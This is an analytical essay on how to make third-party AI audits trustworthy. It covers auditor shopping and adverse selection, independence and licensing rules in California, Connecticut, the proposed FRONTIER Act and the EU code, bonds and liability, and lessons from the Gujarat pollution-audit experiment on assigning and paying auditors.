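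For a customer who knows nothing else about a system, a pass then cuts the estimated chance of a serious fault from 20% to 6.5%. Even if every auditor were honest, the estimate after a pass would be 4.8%, because honest auditors miss some faults.

Now suppose that developers can tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and know whether their own systems are faulty. Every developer with a faulty system picks a dishonest auditor, so all 200 faulty systems pass along with the 800 sound ones. The faulty share among systems that pass is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%, the same as before any audits, so customers learn nothing from a pass. Nine in ten auditors are still honest and careful, but they audit only sound systems.

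This is the worst case of adverse selection, and it assumes that the dishonest tenth of auditors can take on a fifth of all systems. If they could take only their usual 100, the other 100 faulty systems would go to honest auditors, who would miss 20 of them. Then 120 of the 920 passed systems, or 13%, would be faulty. But a dishonest auditor can expand easily, since passing a system without testing it takes very few staff.

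Real developers would sort themselves less neatly, because some don't know about their own faults and others misjudge auditors. But developers don't need certainty to engage in auditor shopping, which is the search for the auditor likely to give the most favourable report. An auditor's reputation for being easy to work with is enough to attract the wrong clients.

The oversight body could respond by admitting fewer dishonest auditors. The table shows how the share of passed systems that are faulty changes if screening raises the proportion of honest auditors from 90% to 99%.

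| How developers and auditors are matched | 90% honest | 99% honest |
|---|---|---|
| By chance | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Faulty developers seek out dishonest auditors, who can't expand | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Faulty developers seek out dishonest auditors, who can expand freely | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Screening auditors does little when they are assigned to developers at random, so random assignment would reduce the need for it. Screening helps much more when developers choose their auditors and dishonest auditors have limited capacity. In the last row it has no effect, because one dishonest auditor with enough capacity can serve every developer that has something to hide.

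### What a filter has to do

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic of such filters in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers there can't see which applicants are able, and a degree separates them only if able people find it cheaper to get one. An entry requirement for auditors works the same way. Honest auditors must find it worth meeting, and dishonest ones must not:

cost to an honest auditor < what admission is worth to it

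cost to a dishonest auditor > what admission is worth to it

The second condition is harder to meet because admission is worth more to a dishonest auditor. Suppose an honest auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one audit. A dishonest auditor makes the same profit plus the $600,000 that the imaginary auditor in the previous section stood to gain from a favourable report, so admission is worth $800,000 to it. Any requirement that costs both of them the same amount, between $200,000 and $800,000, would make adverse selection worse by driving out the honest auditor and keeping the dishonest one.

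### The rules so far

California has gone furthest, with two laws of 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the first, which takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems. No developer has to hire an IVO. The state's Government Operations Agency must develop and publish criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028.

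Many descriptions of SB 813 concern earlier drafts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a June version with a seven-member commission that would have written two tiers of safety standards. In August, AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* described a version that would have protected developers from some lawsuits, and reported that the bill had failed. The law that passed includes neither the commission nor the protection from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to the law's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

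The second Californian law (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. The term covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor that studies only risks outside state law does not need to register.

Connecticut passed an online safety law in May 2026 that includes a trial of IVOs. The trial starts on 1 July 2027, according to the auditing company BABL AI. Under the April version of the bill, the consumer protection commissioner may approve up to five organisations and the trial ends in June 2030, according to *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis by the state legislature's research office, OLR.

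The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go beyond all of these by making audits compulsory. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. A wider group of developers would need a yearly compliance audit, which an unlicensed auditor could perform. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

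Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models. They sign voluntarily, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The developer, rather than a public body, judges whether an evaluator has the expertise and information security that the code asks for and has agreed to protect confidential material.

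### Credentials and plans

A dishonest auditor can hire people with doctorates as easily as an honest one can, so credentials do little to distinguish the two. They can still be worth requiring because they make honest auditors more skilled. In the worked example, if developers are matched with auditors at random, raising the share of faults that honest auditors catch from 80% to 90% would cut the faulty share of passed systems from 6.5% to 4.5%. That is slightly more than the gain from removing nine in ten of the dishonest auditors. The extra skill makes no difference when every faulty developer can find a dishonest auditor, because honest auditors then never see a faulty system.

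Business groups have argued for professional certification on other grounds. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposed an early version of AB 1405 in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who would face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct, and they called the current supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". Their argument is reasonable because someone with a valuable licence has more to lose by lying, though it is also useful to companies that would rather not be audited.

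AB 1405 partly adopts this idea. Accountants licensed in California count as meeting the law's rules on reports, independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the state accountancy board, so an accounting firm caught lying about an AI system could put the rest of its business at risk. But licensing did not prevent the failed Enron audits by Arthur Andersen's Houston partners, and a licence to audit company accounts is poor evidence that someone can find a flaw in an AI system.

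Other auditors face no real test of competence when they register under AB 1405. They give the agency their contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure, from which they may redact trade secrets. The law requires them to put competent people on each audit, but the agency would normally learn of a breach only from a complaint. SB 813 is more demanding. Applicants must submit their methods and qualifications, with documents that let the agency check them, and the agency must consider whether the applicants' staff have enough technical expertise.

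Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act bill both require applicants to submit a detailed plan for assessing systems. A dishonest auditor could easily copy a good plan, but it would then have to do the promised tests or leave a gap between its plan and its records. It is much easier for an investigator to prove that an auditor skipped a test than that it lied about what the results meant. Under the federal bill, an IVO that departs from its plan badly enough to impair its work would lose its licence.

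Connecticut's version lets each applicant propose its own definition of acceptable risk. One organisation could set a lower standard than the other four, attract developers with faulty systems and truthfully report that those systems met it. The state could prevent this by comparing the proposed definitions before approving any.

### Ties to the developer

Brundage and colleagues call for requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships. Disclosure is almost no burden for an honest auditor with no ties. A dishonest auditor with a secret tie has to reveal it or lie, and bank records can expose that lie, though not a false conclusion about a model. SB 813 takes advantage of this by listing material misrepresentation in an application among the grounds the agency must consider for suspension. It also requires designated IVOs to report relevant changes in their funding every year.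 AB 1405's list of registration details, by contrast, includes nothing about who owns or funds an auditor.

Disclosure can reveal only formal ties, so an auditor that hopes for a contract next year has nothing to disclose. An auditor can also disclose a serious conflict and keep working, as METR and Transluce have done, so the oversight body still has to decide which ties disqualify an auditor.

The rules draw that line in different places. SB 813 allows a developer to pay its IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This restriction would not cover the imaginary auditor's $600,000 in gains, because none of that money came from the audit fee. Under SB 813, the agency must also consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement, so whether the law limits those gains will depend on the criteria the agency writes by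 2028.

The FRONTIER Act bill would forbid a developer and the auditor that does its yearly compliance audit from having a financial interest in each other. Anthropic has proposed a similar test, under which an evaluator may not have a financial interest in the developer and the people doing the review must be free of major conflicts of interest. Such a ban limits an honest auditor's investment choices, but a dishonest auditor loses more, because shares in a developer are worth most to someone who can raise their price with a false report.

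The bill would be stricter with licensed IVOs, which would have to demonstrate their independence "from the artificial intelligence industry" as a whole. Accenture would struggle to do so while it promotes Anthropic's tools. The test might also exclude Transluce because of its donors, and perhaps METR because of its free model credits. The bill leaves those judgements to regulations. There is a case for looking at the whole industry, because an auditor that depends on one developer might also be lenient with that developer's rivals if it hopes to work for them. But many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked in the industry or taken its money.

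The EU code calls for evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. SB 813 uses almost the same words but leaves out "financial" and covers financial dependence in a separate provision that permits market-rate payment. Neither text specifies how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer before the auditor counts as dependent. Such a limit matters most when auditors have few clients.

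### Jobs at the audited company

An earlier draft of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law is weaker. It bars an individual from seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job with the company only while taking part in the audit, so the same person can start negotiating the day after the audit ends.

The change went partly in the other direction, since the summaries of the earlier draft mention only accepting a job, not negotiating for one. A ban on talks during the audit covers the most dangerous time, when the auditor has a particular offer to consider. It doesn't prevent an understanding that both sides leave unspoken until the work is done. A 12-month bar makes such an understanding less attractive, because the auditor has to wait a year for the reward and trust the developer not to change its mind. The bar also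 hurts honest auditors who want to change jobs, but they haven't given up anything in return for the offer.

The draft also barred an auditor from examining a company that had employed it in the preceding 12 months. The final law is narrower. It bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for, or materially participated in, the subject of the audit. A developer's former marketing manager could audit its safety tests immediately, but a former safety researcher would have to wait until the 12 months had passed.

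A good reason to keep bars narrow is that broad ones make it harder for auditors to hire. METR already competes with developers for staff, and a recruit who must give up a year of future employment will want more pay or go elsewhere. California could have left junior staff free to move by applying the 12-month bar only to the people who lead an audit and sign its report, who have the most influence over its conclusions.

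### Track records

An oversight body might prefer auditors with long and clean records. In the worked example, that would be a mistake under random matching. An honest auditor there finds a fault in 16% of its audits, because 20% of systems are faulty and it catches 80% of those faults. The chance that it finds none in ten audits is 0.84 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 17%. A dishonest auditor is certain to report none. Seeing ten passes in a row should therefore lower the oversight body's estimate that an auditor is honest:

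0.9 × 0.17 ÷ (0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 61%

That is well below the 90% it started with. But if developers have sorted themselves perfectly, the honest auditors see only sound systems and pass them all. Both types of auditor then have identical records, and the oversight body cannot tell them apart however many past reports it reads. The better developers are at shopping for auditors, the less the oversight body can learn from an auditor's results.

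Market reputation is no safer a guide. Langenbucher (2026) points out in *AI Gatekeepers* that an audit firm may even find it profitable to advertise its flexibility. She proposes relying instead on accreditation and independence rules like those for the EU's notified bodies, private organisations that member states authorise to check products before sale.

An agency also can't judge an auditor by its record if it never sees that record. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company and doesn't have to send the state a copy. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, and the agency can obtain information from them after someone alleges a violation. SB 813 requires yearly reports to the agency and the legislature, but these cover the IVO's methods, funding and governance, not its findings. California could therefore renew an auditor's designation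 for years without knowing how often it had given a company a failing result.

The FRONTIER Act bill does better on this point. At least every six months, a licensed IVO would send an assessment report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The government could also order a further assessment to reproduce earlier findings. Connecticut requires its IVOs to share data with the state's attorney general and report to that office every year.

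The federal bill would also require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives auditors a good reason to report weaknesses in writing. But it penalises auditors who honestly miss a weakness in the same way as those who lie about it. In the worked example with random matching, honest auditors miss a fault in 4% of audits, so if every fault eventually came to light, 87% of honest auditors would lose their licences within 50 audits. Connecticut has a milder rule. After a verified model causes harm, the commissioner may withdraw approval only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the programme's standards or methods.

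New auditors have no record, so a rule that favours experience protects the few organisations already in the market. A dishonest auditor can also gain experience by working honestly for small clients until a large one makes lying worthwhile. An oversight body could instead test newcomers, for example by asking them to examine a system in which it has planted faults. The test would measure their skill, but not how they would behave with a paying client.

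### Fees, bonds and lawsuits

AB 1405 lets the state charge auditors an annual registration fee up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the July 2025 version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final scheme may cost less. If 20 auditors split the estimated cost equally, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000. In the earlier example, where admission was worth $200,000 to an honest auditor and $800,000 to a dishonest one, such a fee would drive out only the honest one. California can avoid this problem by charging less than the full cost, which the law permits.

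A bond works better than a fee because the auditor deposits it on entry and gets it back unless the oversight body proves that the auditor lied. Suppose the bond is $3 million and the auditor could otherwise earn 5% interest on the money, or $150,000 a year. Each year, a dishonest auditor has a 10% chance of being caught and losing the bond, while an honest one has a 1% chance of losing it through a mistaken finding. The bond then costs the honest auditor $180,000 a year, just less than admission is worth to it. It costs the dishonest auditor $450,000, far less than the $800,000 it gains, so both enter.

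A larger bond wouldn't help. The oversight body would need a bond of more than $5.3 million to keep the dishonest auditor out, but the honest one would refuse to post more than $3.3 million. Only a higher chance of exposure solves the problem. If that chance rises to 30%, the $3 million bond costs the dishonest auditor $1.05 million a year, which keeps it out, and the honest auditor still enters. A bond therefore can't replace checking audits. It also excludes honest organisations that don't have $3 million to set aside, unless an insurer or a donor posts the money for them. None of the American laws and bills described here requires a bond.

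The threat of a lawsuit has much the same effect as a bond, and the FRONTIER Act bill would remove most of that threat. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity would most benefit the auditors most likely to be sued, including dishonest ones.

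Some protection from liability may still be justified. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A nonprofit with 35 employees couldn't pay claims on that scale and might refuse the work if one honest mistake could bankrupt it. Langenbucher also argues against strict liability, under which auditors would pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. A cap on damages, or immunity that didn't cover gross negligence, would keep auditors solvent and still leave them something to lose.

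Under one of the most useful provisions in AB 1405, an audit firm may not prevent its employees from reporting suspected violations to the authorities or retaliate against those who do. This places very little burden on honest firms, and few other entry requirements fall so much more heavily on dishonest ones. A dishonest firm has to worry that anyone who saw the test results might report it, including people it later dismisses, and this risk grows with the number of staff on each audit.

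### Minimum terms and the supply of auditors

An oversight body can also set conditions for the audit itself. AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which evaluators often need 20 business days or more, covers an evaluator's independence, access and disclosures. It doesn't license anyone, but a government could refuse to accept reports from audits that fell short of it. SecureBio's four days with the Astra model would then not have counted. Minimum terms give honest auditors something to point to when a developer offers less, and make it harder for dishonest auditors to use poor access as an excuse for finding nothing. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

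Strict conditions can leave too few auditors. Under the EU code, a developer that searches properly, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. A demanding definition of "qualified" could therefore let a developer legitimately avoid an audit it doesn't want. The FRONTIER Act bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out.

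Existing organisations can fill some gaps in expertise by working together. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they form consortia or subcontract parts of an audit, so that a biology specialist could work alongside a security firm. This could let an organisation with a conflict of interest take part indirectly. The federal bill guards against that by holding subcontractors to the same conflict-of-interest rules and keeping the main IVO responsible for the whole report.

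Connecticut allows at most five organisations. If five had equal capacity in the worked example and one was dishonest, it could take 200 of the 1,000 systems, which is exactly the number that are faulty. The state can examine five applicants much more thoroughly than 50, so a dishonest one is less likely to be approved. But according to the OLR analysis, the state's evaluation of the trial may measure industry participation, among other things, and a lenient IVO would score well on that.

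AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay their own IVOs under these schemes. Any developer that wants a lenient report could then hire a lax auditor that had been approved, and developers may never ask the honest approved auditors to examine the systems that most need auditing.

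## Deciding who chooses and pays the auditor

An oversight body could assign the auditor and make the developer pay, or it could pay the auditor from a common fund and let the developer choose. Who chooses the auditor usually matters more than who pays, because an auditor has the most reason to please whoever decides whether it gets more work.

| Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Whose favour the auditor needs |
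|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | The developer's |
| Developer | Common fund | The developer's, since it decides whom to rehire |
| Oversight body | Developer, at a fixed fee | The oversight body's, and the developer's for access |
| Managers of a common fund | Developers, through gifts or a levy | The managers', and the contributors' if they can stop paying |
| Insurer | Insurer | The insurer's, which itself needs the developer's custom |
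| Developer, by deciding whom to let in | Donors | The donors' for money and the developer's for access |
| Government | Taxpayers | That of ministers and senior officials |

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine settings, including aviation and nuclear power. They expect auditors to try to get chosen again, by being lenient if the audited company chooses them and by doing good work if a public body does. They add that many publicly appointed auditors still have conflicts of interest because they also sell consulting.

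The imaginary auditor stood to gain $600,000 from a favourable report: $200,000 from later audits, $300,000 from other services and $100,000 in free use of the developer's models. If a common fund paid the audit fee but the developer still chose the auditor, the auditor would still stand to gain the whole $600,000. If the oversight body assigned auditors and the developer paid a fixed fee, the auditor would no longer stand to gain the $200,000 from later audits. To remove the other $400,000, the oversight body would also have to pay for the auditor's use of the models and bar the auditor from selling other services to the developer.

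Who pays the auditor matters more when the payer also sets the price. A developer that can bargain the fee down can leave an honest auditor without enough money to do the audit.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing both who chooses the auditor and who pays comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

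Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required the more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and water, and sent the regulator a report. The plants chose and paid their auditors under rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At such prices many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

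The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them, chosen at random, under the old system and made these changes for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges carried out back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. A back-check is a second, unannounced measurement of the same thing by someone independent of the first auditor. Half of them took place within ten days of the audit visit.
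4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

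False reports of compliance were 81% less common under the new system, at a rate of about 5%. Auditors still reported suspiciously many soot and dust readings just below the limit, so the changes did not end false reporting.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest reports probably changed what plants did only where a bad report had serious consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and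 brought benefits worth $7,300.

### The same auditors under both systems

To check whether the new system worked only by attracting more honest firms, the researchers compared each firm's reports under the new system with its own reports under the old one. They could do this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. Without this adjustment, the difference between the two groups of plants was 15 points, so a better set of firms can't explain the result.

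The comparison also makes it unlikely that higher income let firms do better work, since the extra money would have helped them at all their plants. Another version of the comparison subtracts the back-check readings to account for real differences in pollution. Its result is in the same direction but is too imprecise to rule out chance.

An oversight body may be able to get more truthful reports even if it can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. The regulator in Gujarat didn't have to find better auditors first, because the same firms that filed false reports for one plant filed more truthful ones for another in the same season.

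### Why the parts can't be separated

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much random assignment, the pool and the checks each contributed to the 81% fall.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If auditors get higher pay but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If someone checks their work but plants still choose the auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, they will go on inventing readings.

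The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at plants under the new system, but not at the others. The researchers had not randomised the timing of that change, so something else could have caused the rise. Audit firms that had recently faced a surprise back-check at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised that their work there could be checked too.

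Extra profit probably did not make auditors honest. The researchers estimated that taking the measurements added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor that switched from inventing readings under the old system to taking them under the new one would have earned about 5,000 rupees less per audit. An oversight body that copied the higher fee but not the checks would therefore have no reason to expect Gujarat's results.

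### What carries over to AI

The back-checks worked because there is an agreed way to measure pollution. Two technicians who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a large and repeated gap points to dishonesty or carelessness. AI auditors have no comparable way to measure AI systems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results vary more as systems become more complex. Two honest AI auditors could easily disagree, which makes it harder to check their work and to pay them for accuracy.

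Random assignment would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with next year's audit, even if the science is too vague for precise measurement. But the auditor would still depend on the developer during the audit, because the developer decides which documents, models and employees the auditor sees. An industrial plant, by contrast, can do little to keep an auditor away from its chimney. An assigned AI auditor might be able to offer a softer report in exchange for better access, so the oversight body would also have to set a minimum level of access.

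Developers may also cooperate less with an auditor they did not choose. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. A developer that invites an auditor in may show it problems that a compulsory auditor would not think to ask about. Losing that openness matters, but mainly for developers that already wanted to know about their problems.

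AI systems also take much longer to learn than a textile plant. For audits with a long learning period, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year at a time. In the earlier example, each audit cost $1 million, and an auditor's first audit cost $300,000 more because the auditor had to learn the developer's systems. Six yearly audits would cost $6.3 million with one auditor, $7.8 million with a new auditor drawn every year, and $6.6 million with two auditors serving three years each. If the developer can't shorten or extend the three years, the auditor gains nothing by pleasing it.

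No one has tried the full package for long. In every market the researchers knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly. They warned that the results might weaken after two years if, for example, the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. The money in the pool was raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether companies would pay into such a fund or try to control it.

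### The case for letting developers choose

Supporters of private regulation want developers to keep choosing their own auditors because they think competition would make auditors better. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Besides auditing, the private regulators could set technical requirements for the companies that signed up with them and fine those that broke the rules.

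Companies could switch regulators to save money or time. In theory they couldn't switch to escape scrutiny, because every regulator would have to meet the government's targets to keep its licence. In one example, a government wants to stop terrorists from using AI models to make biological weapons. It requires developers to hire a licensed company to attack their models in search of weaknesses. A panel of experts judges whether each licensed company's methods give enough confidence that the models are safe.

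Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for governing it. Hadfield and Clark think governments are bad at inventing such tools, and that developers invent them to serve their own goals. They argue that a guaranteed market would give investors and engineers a reason to build the tools independently. Such a market might also make oversight easier, since a government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that cheated.

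Fathom, a nonprofit that backed California's SB 813, promotes a similar idea. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that independent verifiers working to government standards could keep factual questions about safety separate from politics. As Scholl describes Fathom's version, developers would opt in and get some protection from lawsuits in return. The verifier could not fine a developer. Its only serious penalty would be to refuse certification, and it would lose its own fee by doing so.

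Scholl replies that verifiers who depend on developers for business will meet the government's minimum standard as quickly and cheaply as they can. Customers won't necessarily object, because some would rather have extra features than extra safety, and much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. Penalties can also be small. He gives the example of the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, who paid a fine of just $745,000. Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for lenient verifiers, but Scholl points out that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation.

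The disagreement depends on whether the government can measure the outcomes it wants. If it can, a lenient regulator will miss its targets and lose its licence, so developers can safely choose their own regulator. This is plausible for frequent harms such as car accidents or fraudulent payments, which Hadfield and Clark use as examples, but much less plausible for rare disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the companies under a strict regulator together have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under a lenient regulator have a 3% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one still has about a 74% chance. The government would learn very little from their records and would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, as the panel of experts does in the example about biological weapons.

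Hadfield and Clark concede much of this. They say a competitive market is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of AI, and that private regulators might help their customers cheat. They cite as warnings the credit rating agencies and the American aviation regulator, whose supervision of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

Auditors could still compete if the oversight body assigned them to developers. It could give more audits, or better-paid ones, to the auditors that did the best work, much as the Gujarat researchers paid more for accuracy. Auditors would then have a reason to improve their methods without having to please developers. The oversight body would need some way to recognise good work, but so would a government that licensed private regulators.

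### The costs of assignment

A lottery might assign a biology specialist to examine a model's hacking abilities. In guidelines cited by Jefferson Public Radio, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that AI evaluation can require experts in fields as different as privacy, mental health and cybersecurity. Developers know their own systems, so they may be better than officials at choosing auditors with the right expertise.

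The worked example from the previous section gives an idea of how much bad matching would matter. In that example, 200 of 1,000 systems were faulty, and 90% of auditors were honest and caught 80% of the faults they examined. Suppose that honest auditors catch only 40% of faults outside their specialism, and that a careless lottery sends half of all audits to the wrong specialists. Honest auditors would then catch 60% of faults on average, missing 72 of the 180 faulty systems they examined. Dishonest auditors would pass the other 20, so about 10% of the systems that passed would be faulty.

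That is worse than the 6.5% under a well-matched lottery, but better than the 13% when developers with faulty systems sought out dishonest auditors who couldn't take on extra work. With these numbers, assigning auditors would work better than letting developers choose them unless honest auditors' average catch rate fell below about 44%. A sensible oversight body would do better than the careless lottery by drawing only from auditors qualified for the job.

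Security requirements can make it harder for an oversight body to choose an auditor. An auditor may have to see a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Stein and colleagues note that how much an outside auditor can see depends on its security clearance. If the oversight body can assign only people who already have clearance, it may have very few to choose from, and many of them may have worked for the government or the developers. The body could reduce this problem by clearing a pool of auditors in advance.

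Developers will also want the right to refuse an auditor, sometimes with good reason, for example if the auditor works for a competitor. But a developer that can refuse without explanation will refuse the strictest auditor on the list. The oversight body could require a written reason and decide whether to accept it.

Officials who assign auditors could also misuse that power by sending a lenient auditor to a company the government likes and a hostile one to a company it doesn't. A public lottery among qualified auditors protects against both this and auditor shopping, because neither the officials nor the company controls the draw. It protects less if officials can decide case by case who qualifies, so they should settle the list before they know which company is next.

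Public contracting can also be slow. Stein and colleagues describe tendering, in which a public body invites bids for each job, as inflexible compared with a private market. A developer planning to release a model in three weeks can't wait three months for an auditor. Appointing auditors for fixed terms of several years would help, because one would already be in place when the developer finished a new model.

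### Common funds and levies

Developers can pay auditors collectively instead of each paying its own. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators. She hopes this would avoid repeating the mistakes of the bond-rating business.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would both select and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year at each of the top companies, Koivula and Tlaie estimate contributions of roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. They say this is about what large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund would move assessors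 to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report attempts to interfere with their work.

Capital spending is easy to find in company accounts, but it is a poor measure for developers that rent their computers. A charge on the computing used to train each model would reach them too. Trout (2024) proposes such a charge as part of a compulsory government insurance programme for AI disasters. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run based on its effective compute, a measure of computing power that allows for improvements in training methods. Developers couldn't lower this fee by getting a better audit report, so it wouldn't give them a new reason to want one.

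Deciding who governs the money is harder. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, but they also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four AI companies, set it up and provide the first money. The AI Safety Fund is a small precedent. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors committed more than $10 million to it in 2023 for outside research. An independent organisation, the Meridian Institute, handed out the grants, but Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reported that the advisory committee included representatives of AI companies.

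That arrangement may be acceptable for research grants, since the companies benefit from good research, but it would be more dangerous for audits. Suppose five developers each gave a fifth of a fund's budget and could withdraw at any time. A single damaging report could then cost the fund 20% of its income, and its managers would know this when they chose the next auditor. Even if no developer ever complained, they might learn to avoid auditors who cause trouble.

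A compulsory levy removes that threat, because a developer that disliked a report would still have to pay. Developers should also have no vote on which auditor is assigned to which company. They could reasonably keep a say in the confidentiality rules, which affect them all and don't decide any particular case.

### Donors and governments

Donors already pay for much of this work. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. METR's recent fundraising suggests that money is less scarce than it was, at least for the best-known organisation.

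The source of the gifts may be a bigger problem than the amount. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what happens when an AI company's staff become the main donors to the organisations meant to oversee it. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI has accepted gifts from employees of leading AI companies, and its founder, Miles Brundage, has described them as people who "would like to see more accountability". Such donors don't necessarily want lenient audits, but an auditor can't be sure how they would react to a report that threatened their wealth. A donor could reduce the problem by giving to a common fund that chose the auditors itself.

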